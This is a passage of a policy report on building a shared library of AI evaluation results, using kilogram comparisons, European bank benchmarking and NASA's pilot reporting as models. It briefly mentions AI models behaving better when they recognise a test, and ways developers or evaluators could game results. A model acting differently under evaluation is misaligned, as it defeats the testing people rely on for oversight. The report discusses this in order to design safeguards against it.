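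The formula assumes that the reference is independent of the laboratory. If the laboratory's result was included in the average, it pulled the reference towards itself, so *U*ᵣ² is subtracted instead of added. Stock and colleagues made this correction in the figures below, from which the normalised errors can be calculated.

| Institute | Difference from reference | Expanded uncertainty | Normalised error |
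|---|---|---|---|
| METAS, Switzerland | −40.4 µg | 107.5 µg | −0.38 |
| NIST, United States | −4.3 µg | 23.6 µg | −0.18 |
| NRC, Canada | +20.2 µg | 19.8 µg | +1.02 |

The Swiss result was twice as far from the reference as the Canadian one, but only the Canadian result fell outside its stated uncertainty. The normalised error is therefore higher when the stated uncertainty is too small, as well as when the result is inaccurate. A value of 1.02 is weak evidence of a fault, since the chance that at least one of ten sound results will fall outside the limits is more than one in three. The results as a whole passed a consistency test.

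The same calculation works for AI tests. The average of the British and American GSM8K scores, 95.6%, can serve as the reference for Singapore's. If all three institutes used the standard 1,319 questions, Singapore's original score of 89.9% has a normalised error of about −3.1, and its score after debugging, 96.2%, has a normalised error of about 0.5.

This calculation includes only sampling error. Measurement laboratories have to list all the main sources of uncertainty, including those in their own equipment. An AI evaluator would have to include the effects of the prompt, the harness and the grader. Otherwise, the normalised error could flag valid results that, like the SQuAD2.0 scores, differ only in elicitation.

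### What laboratories do about an outlier

If a result looks wrong, the pilot institute asks the laboratory to check it before anyone drafts the report. The laboratory has four weeks to reply. According to BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-3*, the pilot should not reveal how large the discrepancy is or whether the result is too high or too low. A laboratory that knew its result was too high might look only for mistakes that had raised it, and stop when it had found enough of them.

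Sometimes nobody finds the cause of an unusual result. China's institute sent two weights for the kilogram comparison, and its results for them disagreed by 195 µg. The institute checked its work and found nothing wrong. One weight may have changed between its main measurement and a later stability check, but nobody could confirm this. The institute and BIPM agreed to leave that weight out of the calculations, but Stock and colleagues still show it in the report with an explanation.

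Germany's institute had a smaller problem of this kind. Its results for two weights differed by 14.5 µg, and similar gaps had appeared in 2019 and 2021. Investigations in 2023 and 2024 found no clear cause. Both results stayed in the comparison because the gap was about the size of its expanded uncertainty.

Repeated comparisons have brought some results closer together. The difference between the Canadian and German results fell from 50 µg in the 2021 comparison to 28 µg in the latest one. But laboratories still base everyday calibrations on a consensus value calculated from the last three comparisons. They don't yet use their own independent measurements of the kilogram because in 2017 the results behind the new definition disagreed by more than their uncertainties could explain. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March 2026* explains that the latest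 value makes masses 12 µg lower than under the old definition.

### European banks

Banks have to hold capital to absorb possible losses. Some calculate the required amount with their own models, so two banks with the same investments could get different answers. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, checks for this every year.

For market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, the EBA gives every bank the same invented portfolios. In the 2025 exercise, 43 banks from 13 countries received 105 financial instruments, combined into 168 portfolios. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) describes how the banks first reported what each instrument was worth, which showed whether they had understood the instructions. National supervisors investigated prices outside the middle half of the results and could ask banks to resubmit them. About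 half of all prices fall outside that range by definition, so the check was a broad search for misunderstandings. The banks then ran their risk models.

The EBA treats a result as an outlier if it is at least two truncated standard deviations from the median. "Truncated" means that the highest and lowest 5% of results don't count towards the standard deviation, so extreme values don't inflate it. The EBA sends the outliers to national supervisors, who raise them with the banks.

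To measure disagreement, the EBA uses the interquartile dispersion:

dispersion = |(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) ÷ (*Q*₃ + *Q*₁)|

The middle half of the results lies between *Q*₁ and *Q*₃. For one contract to exchange currencies at a later date, these were 77,524 and 99,685. The dispersion is their difference divided by their sum, 22,161 ÷ 177,209, or about 13%.

That figure understates the disagreement because the EBA excludes outliers from its published statistics. For this contract, 37 banks submitted a price, but the statistics cover only 32. A precedent library that published its normal ranges this way would need to report how many results it had excluded.

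### Have banks moved towards the average?

Banks' results have become more alike on some measures. The table shows the average dispersion for three of them. Value at risk is the ten-day loss that a bank should exceed only 1% of the time. Stressed value at risk is the same calculation with data from a past crisis. The incremental risk charge covers rarer losses over a year, such as those from defaults.

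| Exercise | Value at risk | Stressed value at risk | Incremental risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| 2021 | 27% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 21% | 28% | 45% |
| 2023 | 16% | 21% | 42% |
| 2024 | 14% | 21% | 44% |
| 2025 | 14% | 27% | 43% |

The dispersion for value at risk has halved since 2021, but the 2021 figure was unusually high because of market turmoil during the pandemic. Stressed value at risk became more dispersed in 2025, and the dispersion for the incremental risk charge has barely changed since 2021.

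The clearest improvement came from better instructions. The dispersion of banks' valuations of currency instruments rose from 3% in 2022 to 19% in 2024, then fell back to 3% in 2025. The EBA attributes the latest fall mainly to a clearer explanation of how to record one type of contract. Banks had been interpreting the instructions differently, and the fall came from correcting this rather than from better models. The same problem arises when AI evaluators use different prompts under the same test name.

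The EBA also did something like rescoring, using a single method to calculate value at risk from the daily profits and losses that some banks' models had produced. The results generally varied less than the banks' own figures, except for commodities, so the final calculation explained only part of the disagreement. The rest came from earlier choices, such as which risks a model included.

Banks get different results even when regulators set the formula. EBA (2026) reports that banks' results under the main part of the standardised approach had an average dispersion of 8%, and that seven banks were referred for further supervisory review.

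The record is longer for credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay, where the EBA compares banks' estimates for their real loans. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) followed 40 banks' estimates of how likely companies were to default. The range that covered all but the most extreme banks shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The range of the middle half hardly changed, so the narrowing came mainly from outlying banks moving closer to the rest. Estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults showed no clear trend.

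The benchmarking may have contributed to this change, but regulators also issued new modelling rules and carried out a large review of banks' models in the same decade. The EBA suggests only that the work of regulators and supervisors in general may explain it. Moving towards the average also doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. A bank with an unusual but correct model could avoid awkward questions by copying its peers, and an AI developer or evaluator might be tempted to do the same.

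### What supervisors did with the flags

Most unusual market-risk results had an explanation that supervisors accepted. They returned assessments of 39 banks.

| Supervisor's assessment | Banks |
|---|---|
| Consistent with the benchmark | 25 |
| Too high or too low, with a justification | 12 |
| Too low, without a justification | 1 |
| Too high, without a justification | 1 |

Supervisors planned or reported action at only three banks. The most common explanation for a deviation was a difference in method. In other cases, the explanation was that the invented portfolios didn't resemble the bank's real business or that the bank had used different data. No one outside the supervisory system checked these justifications, so we can't conclude from them that 12 of the 14 deviations were harmless.

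In the credit-risk exercise, supervisors judged almost half of the estimates adequate. For several types of loan, typically 10–13% were unjustified underestimates, which could leave a bank with too little capital. Yet in 49% of responses, supervisors said they had not used the results to find new underestimates. The EBA explains that existing measures were often already dealing with the problem. Benchmarking therefore seems to have been more useful for confirming known weaknesses than for discovering new ones.

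The EBA has interrupted the series for market-risk models, deciding not to collect results in 2026 because most of the banks that use these models are expected to switch to the standardised approach.

### American pilots

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how early they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

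The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences. In 1976, the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over handling the reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and others.

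A report combines a written account with fixed fields, such as the type of aircraft, the weather and the phase of flight. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip. Analysts read the report, look for urgent hazards and may phone the reporter to ask what happened. They then return the strip to the reporter as proof of submission and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details or make them less precise. For example, the public database gives the month instead of the date and a six-hour period instead of the exact time.

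Pilots also have a practical reason to report. If they file within ten days and meet some other conditions, the FAA will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Analysts at NASA's aviation safety reporting system use their judgement, not a statistical test for outliers, to decide which reports describe a serious hazard. NASA then sends a warning to the FAA or whoever else could fix it, but can't order anyone to act. The system's effect on the number of accidents is hard to isolate because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

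The reports can't show how common a problem is. If 500 pilots a year land on the wrong runway and 20% of them report it, NASA gets 100 reports. If the share who report rises to 30%, it gets 150, even though flying has become no more dangerous. NASA warns against using the database to estimate how often events occur, and treats the number of reports as a minimum. To estimate rates, its researchers instead interviewed more than 20,000 pilots by phone between 2001 and 2004 about how often they had experienced particular events.

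Anonymity and the penalty waiver would be harder to copy for AI. Hundreds of thousands of people hold American pilot's licences, so an unnamed report could usually have come from many people, while an AI profile may have only a few plausible sources. The waiver works only if the regulator has a penalty to waive, and most countries have few binding rules on AI evaluation.

NASA's phone call is easier to copy. A custodian could question the evaluator about missing settings or strange scores before removing any names. Unlike NASA, it should then keep the identities under seal, as described earlier, so that each profile can still be traced to its source.

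### What carries over to AI

These systems are slow by AI standards. The kilogram comparison ran from September 2024 to December 2025. Banks recorded their positions for the market-risk exercise in January 2025, and the EBA published its report in June 2026. An AI library on either timetable would mostly compare models that developers had already replaced.

Evaluators could still borrow the idea of a shared object by using an open-weight model whose files never change. It would serve the same purpose as a travelling kilogram, but they could copy it in hours instead of shipping it. If an evaluator's score for that model rose from 62% to 70% on the same questions, the model could not have improved, so the evaluator's set-up would be the first thing to check. When the model became too weak to be informative, evaluators could test it alongside its replacement to connect the old results to the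 new ones. BIPM similarly uses a set of stable weights to connect its kilogram comparisons over time.

The reference value for the kilogram is an average of the participants' results, so AI evaluation's lack of a true value is a smaller difference than it seems. Agreement between the kilogram participants is still strong evidence, because a balance and a silicon sphere rely on different physics and are unlikely to share an error. AI evaluators may all use the same questions, answer key and harness, so they could share errors. Weighting by uncertainty could also be misleading for AI, because an evaluator with 10,000 questions would get 25 times the weight of one with 400, even if its prompt was badly written.

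For some measurements, a committee may decide that no reference value is appropriate. BIPM notes that institutes then compare their results in pairs. Pairwise comparison would suit AI tests that depend on judgement, such as tests of whether a response is harmful. A library could report, for example, that French and British graders disagreed on 12% of responses, without declaring either group correct.

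The EBA's method is hard to use for AI because there are few developers. Quartiles are not very informative for a group of five companies, and even the EBA has trouble with its commodity instruments, where the statistics use prices from only about 13 banks. The normalised error can work with few participants, because each states its own uncertainty and all measure the same thing. Ten institutes were enough for the kilogram comparison, and a similar number of AI institutes could compare their results for one shared model.

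Unlike a kilogram, an AI model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. None of the three systems solves this problem, although bank supervisors face a version of it, because banks know which portfolios are invented and could take extra care with them. The EBA cautions that the results don't directly show whether a bank holds enough capital for its real investments.

For credit risk, supervisors can at least compare banks' predictions with actual defaults. The EBA grouped banks by their average default rates over ten years. Banks whose borrowers had defaulted more often generally predicted more defaults, but the groups' predictions overlapped so much that actual risk explained only part of the differences. The AI equivalent would be to compare a system's profile with how often it fails in ordinary use. Voluntary incident reports couldn't supply that rate, for the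 same reason that pilots' reports can't, so developers or regulators would have to check a random sample of real use.

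## Who should maintain the library, and under what rules?

The International Network is probably the best custodian to start with, because its members already hold many of the results the library would need. The custodian would decide which results look suspicious, so somebody else should hear appeals. No single government should be able to look up the developers' names.

### Six possible custodians

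The ratings in the table are judgements about how each kind of organisation works today. Nobody has tested any of them in this role.

| Custodian | Access to results | Independence | Security | Funding | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national institute | Good at home | Depends on its government | Good | Steady while the government supports it | Poor |
| International Network | Good where national law allows sharing | Fair, since members can check one another | As good as the member that hosts it | Depends on its members | Good among members |
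| Intergovernmental body | Poor at first | Good | Good, once built | Steady | Very good |
| Independent non-profit | Only what others agree to give | Good if no funder dominates | Expensive to build | Uncertain | Fair |
| Research community | Mostly public results | Fair | Unsuitable for secrets | Mostly donated time | Fair |
| Industry association | Good for members' own tests | Poor | Good | Ample | Poor |

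Access matters most, because even a well-run library is useless without recent profiles. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, that results from tests of unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that produce them. Government institutes are the main exception. One of them could build a secure library fairly quickly, but other countries might not trust it, especially after the reported American request to test new models before the British institute does. A French or Chinese developer would have good reason to hesitate before sending its worst results to an American or British institute.

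Having the Network maintain the library would spread control among several governments, but the Network is a forum of institutes, so one member would have to host the records. A host country without a leading AI developer would have less to gain from misusing them. Singapore is a plausible choice because its institute has led several of the joint tests.

An intergovernmental body could include China, which takes part in BIPM's measurement comparisons but doesn't belong to the Network. Governments founded BIPM by treaty in 1875 and still fund it, so such a body can last. But negotiating a new treaty could take years, and developers would replace their leading models several times before the library opened. Adding the library to an existing organisation, such as the OECD, would be faster.

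A non-profit could be more neutral if it chose its funders carefully. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that AI companies, governments and outside donors all fund non-profit auditors, and that no auditor depend on a single funder. The same advice would suit the library's custodian. But a non-profit has no power to demand results, and it would need expensive security before developers trusted it with their names.

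The research community behind Every Eval Ever already runs the broadest public collection. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that everyone needs but no single organisation has enough incentive to build. Their open database would be a good place to keep a library's public records, but not its private key.

An industry association such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could supply internal results that nobody else has. But if it maintained the library, its members would be judging their own results and those of their competitors, so they would be better as contributors.

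Organisations could split the work. The Network could write the rules, one member could host the confidential records, and Every Eval Ever could publish the rest. Several institutions could each hold part of the private key.

Institutes that can't send records abroad could keep them at home and share only summaries. Suppose three institutes hold 12, 10 and 8 profiles of office agents, with average rule-breaking rates of 8%, 9% and 10%. The overall average is:

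(12 × 8 + 10 × 9 + 8 × 10) ÷ 30 = 8.9%

The custodian could also calculate the overall standard deviation if each institute reported its own. But it couldn't work out the overall median from three separate medians, and the robust score for outliers depends on the median. For that, the institutes would also have to report how many profiles fall in each narrow range, which would reveal more about individual systems.

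### What became of three earlier proposals

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed an organisation of AI developers and outside evaluators. They thought that evaluators were too few and too similar, and that barriers to sharing knowledge were wasting effort. A central body would also simplify communication, because twenty organisations would need only twenty agreements with it, instead of 190 with one another.

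The plan was to collect feedback, do more research, hold workshops, raise money and then create the consortium, but nobody appears to have created it. The Network, which started work the following year, does some of the coordination, but its members are governments and the European Commission. Letting developers join would have improved access to results, but it might have given them a say in how others judged their systems. A precedent library could let developers contribute and comment on the rules without giving them a vote on individual results.

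In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) took the next proposal as far as working software. They wanted to reuse audits that had taken several months per system and been applied only once. Their "evaluation authority" is a set of secure, automated tests that a trusted organisation maintains. A developer submits a model, the software runs it on secret test data, and the developer gets a report of only the overall findings. Because the data stay secret, developers can't easily train a model to pass without fixing the underlying problem.

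The prototype had one test for language models, which measured how well they recognised people's names from different languages. Chadda and colleagues used this test to compare three public models. They also added a test for image classifiers, to show that the software could handle other systems, and released the code. The prototype doesn't seem to have become an authority that regulators or leading developers rely on.

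Results from an evaluation authority would be unusually easy to compare, since it would test every system in the same way. But the authority would need access to each system, and developers of closed models may not want to upload them to someone else's computers.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) deals with sharing flaws rather than scores. It explains that researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, or nobody, even though similar systems may have the same flaw. It proposes a standard report, covering how to reproduce the flaw and, where relevant, how often it appears, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected. As of December 2026, no central body appears to do this for the whole industry.

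A precedent library would need a similar way to send out warnings. If one institute found a bug in a harness, the custodian would have to tell every evaluator that had used the same version.

### Admission and access

An evaluator should register a test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The custodian would number the planned test and later expect a result, a note that the test failed, or an explanation of why the evaluator cancelled it. Other users could then see how many results were missing. The evaluator would also have to submit the minimum record and pass an independent check before the profile became a precedent.

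The library should accept and lock an evaluator's result before showing the evaluator the reference group. Otherwise, the evaluator could adjust the result to match it.

The custodian could encourage institutes to share results by giving full access only to those that contribute. But this would exclude countries that can't yet afford their own tests and may have the most to gain from seeing others' results. Requiring contributions only from organisations that run evaluations would be a fair compromise. Everyone with detailed access should agree not to try to identify the anonymised systems, and the custodian should log their searches.

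### Correcting a record without erasing it

Every Eval Ever has detailed rules for changes and disputes. Its core maintainers make routine decisions themselves, such as accepting records that pass the software checks. For larger changes, such as a new policy on duplicates, someone makes a proposal, the community discusses it and the maintainers decide. If the maintainers can't reach a consensus, the majority decides and the change log records the dissenting views.

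The maintainers have the final say in disputes, but they don't decide which of two valid evaluations is right. Batzner and colleagues give the example of an agent's developers who complain that a public leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the leaderboard's result, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a result from the current harness.

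Nobody alters an accepted record, because other people may already have used it in an analysis. To correct a small mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and each version links to the other. If a record was submitted in error or relies on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a short reason, but don't delete it. These rules were untested when Batzner and colleagues published them, because nobody had yet disputed a record.

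A precedent library could adopt most of this, but it would have to allow some deletions, because a record might accidentally contain a dangerous prompt or a developer's name. The custodian could remove the content, keep the record's number and note the reason.

The custodian would also need to trace the effects of a correction. Suppose a harness bug affected 12 of the 30 profiles in a reference group. If the library records which profiles were used in each comparison, the custodian can find every comparison that included any of those 12, repeat it and tell the evaluators whose results now look different.

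In Every Eval Ever, a record remains valid under the schema version in use when the contributor submitted it. A library should also number the versions of its flagging rules, so that someone looking at an old flag can see which cutoff applied.

The custodian should publish, in advance, its conditions for retiring profiles. For example, it might remove a profile from reference groups after twelve months, or once nearly every new system gets full marks on the test. Without fixed conditions, a developer could press the custodian to retire an inconvenient profile early.

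### When the library flags a result

The custodian should tell both the evaluator and the developer about a flag and give each a chance to respond. The table shows one possible timetable.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the logs and send the notice | Custodian | 2 working days |
| Check the record and rescore the answers | Evaluator | 10 working days |
| Reply to the findings | Developer | 10 working days |
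| Confirm the result, correct it or mark it as disputed | Custodian | 5 working days |
| Decide any appeal | Independent panel | 20 working days |

This would take up to 27 working days without an appeal or a new test run. The notice should name the test. As in the comparisons between measurement laboratories, it should not reveal whether the score looks too high or too low.

Telling the developer about a flagged result is risky because the developer might press the evaluator to drop the matter. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, whose company sells AI audits, stresses that evaluators need to be free to report unfavourable findings. But the developer may be the only one who knows that the model changed during the test, and a mistaken flag could harm the developer. Securing the logs before notifying the developer would prevent either side from changing the evidence.

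A duty to reply may matter more than the exact timetable. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. In 154 cases (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the share they ignored could be much lower. A library could make this clearer by storing the developer's reply beside the result, or a note that none arrived by the deadline.

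The appeal panel should decide only whether the record is accurate and whether the custodian followed the rules. Every Eval Ever has no separate panel, which is reasonable for a research database where a disputed label does little damage. A shared profile library needs one because a regulator might delay a product while evaluators investigate a flag.

### Conflicts of interest

Nobody should judge a case about a company that employs them, funds them or competes with their employer. Every Eval Ever's published governance rules don't include this restriction, although Batzner's co-authors include employees of Meta and IBM, which both develop AI models.

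The library should also record who paid for each test. Longpre and Appel distinguish tests by the developer, by contractors and by researchers without a contract with the developer. Batzner and colleagues describe only three labels for evaluators: the developer, an independent party and the contributor of the record. None of these clearly fits an auditor paid by the developer. If paid auditors had a separate label, users could check whether those auditors report systematically more favourable results than unpaid researchers do.

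Evaluators can have conflicts of interest other than payment. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. Evaluators should declare such work when they register a test, and users should be able to leave those evaluators' results out of a reference group.

### How people could misuse the library

Developers might submit only their good results. Suppose office agents' rule-breaking rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 9% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and developers withhold every result above 9%. The library's average would fall to 7% and its standard deviation to 1.5 points. An honest developer's rate of 12% would then be 3.3 standard deviations above the average instead of 1.2, and the custodian would probably flag it.

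Registration makes missing results visible, but a developer could still run a test in private and register it only after a good score. The best defence is to build reference groups mainly from outside evaluators' results and keep developers' own results separate. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* also suggests that auditors should commit in advance to publishing their results when a model launches. If a company wants its own tools in the test, the auditor could report two scores, one with those tools and one with a standard setup. Not all missing results are withheld deliberately. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that many academic projects also don't release their code or results.

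An evaluator who knows the normal range could also repeat a test until the score looks ordinary. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 16% of its actions, and the highest rate in its reference group is 14%. In a test of 100 independent actions, it has about a 35% chance of scoring 14% or less. With five attempts, the chance of at least one such score is about 88%. Locking results before showing the reference group makes this harder, but an evaluator may remember the range from an earlier visit, so someone else would still need to repeat tests at random.

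Regulators might copy earlier verdicts instead of judging for themselves. If three regulators each have an 80% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the chance stays at 80%, although three matching verdicts look like stronger evidence. Regulators should therefore record a provisional verdict before they see anyone else's. A normal result isn't necessarily a safe one, so they should base safety thresholds on the harm a failure could do, not on the average score.

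A library could also expose dangerous test questions, such as those about weapons, and developers could train models on the answers. It should leave such questions with the evaluator and store only the scores, as Chadda and colleagues do with their test data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluators, like model owners, need privacy, because otherwise it is hard to trust their independence or results. However, outsiders can't spot a badly written question in a secret test. A security-cleared reviewer from another institute could check the questions without taking copies.

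Large developers would probably supply most of the profiles, so a small company with an unusual but sound system might face more flags and have fewer staff to answer them. Desai has a similar concern that AI audits could leave gaps in the market if small firms can't afford them. Giving each model family equal weight would help, as would paying for re-validation from a common fund. The custodian should also publish how often flags are false for small and large developers, and change the rule if small developers get more false flags.

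### What companies and governments have already promised

Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but not to pool the auditors' findings. On 29 September 2026, representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

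In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

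None of these commitments requires a company to share an audit with other companies or with a library. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could use those meetings to adopt a common record and ask their auditors to submit anonymised profiles. Even then, the results might be hard to compare because, as Desai points out, the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

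Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They agreed to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public shared repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

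The repository would be the closest official counterpart to a precedent library. But it would be public, and signatories could withhold anything they consider sensitive, which might include the results an evaluator most needs for comparison. The signatories have not set a deadline, chosen a custodian, or made any provision for removing names or checking new results against old ones. They recognise that the Network can help make evaluation results more comparable, so it is an obvious candidate to run the repository.

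The signatories also commit to sharing information about serious incidents and to early warning systems, but they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for doing so would help. Incident alerts couldn't replace a library of ordinary results. But if re-validation confirmed that a model had a dangerous new capability, the library's custodian could alert other governments at once.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The Dutch government's list has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list. Of the Network's ten founding members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are on the Dutch list.

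Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both the accord and the Paris Call. They will soon have outside auditors, and they have promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. It is unclear whether that promise covers an auditor's report to the board.
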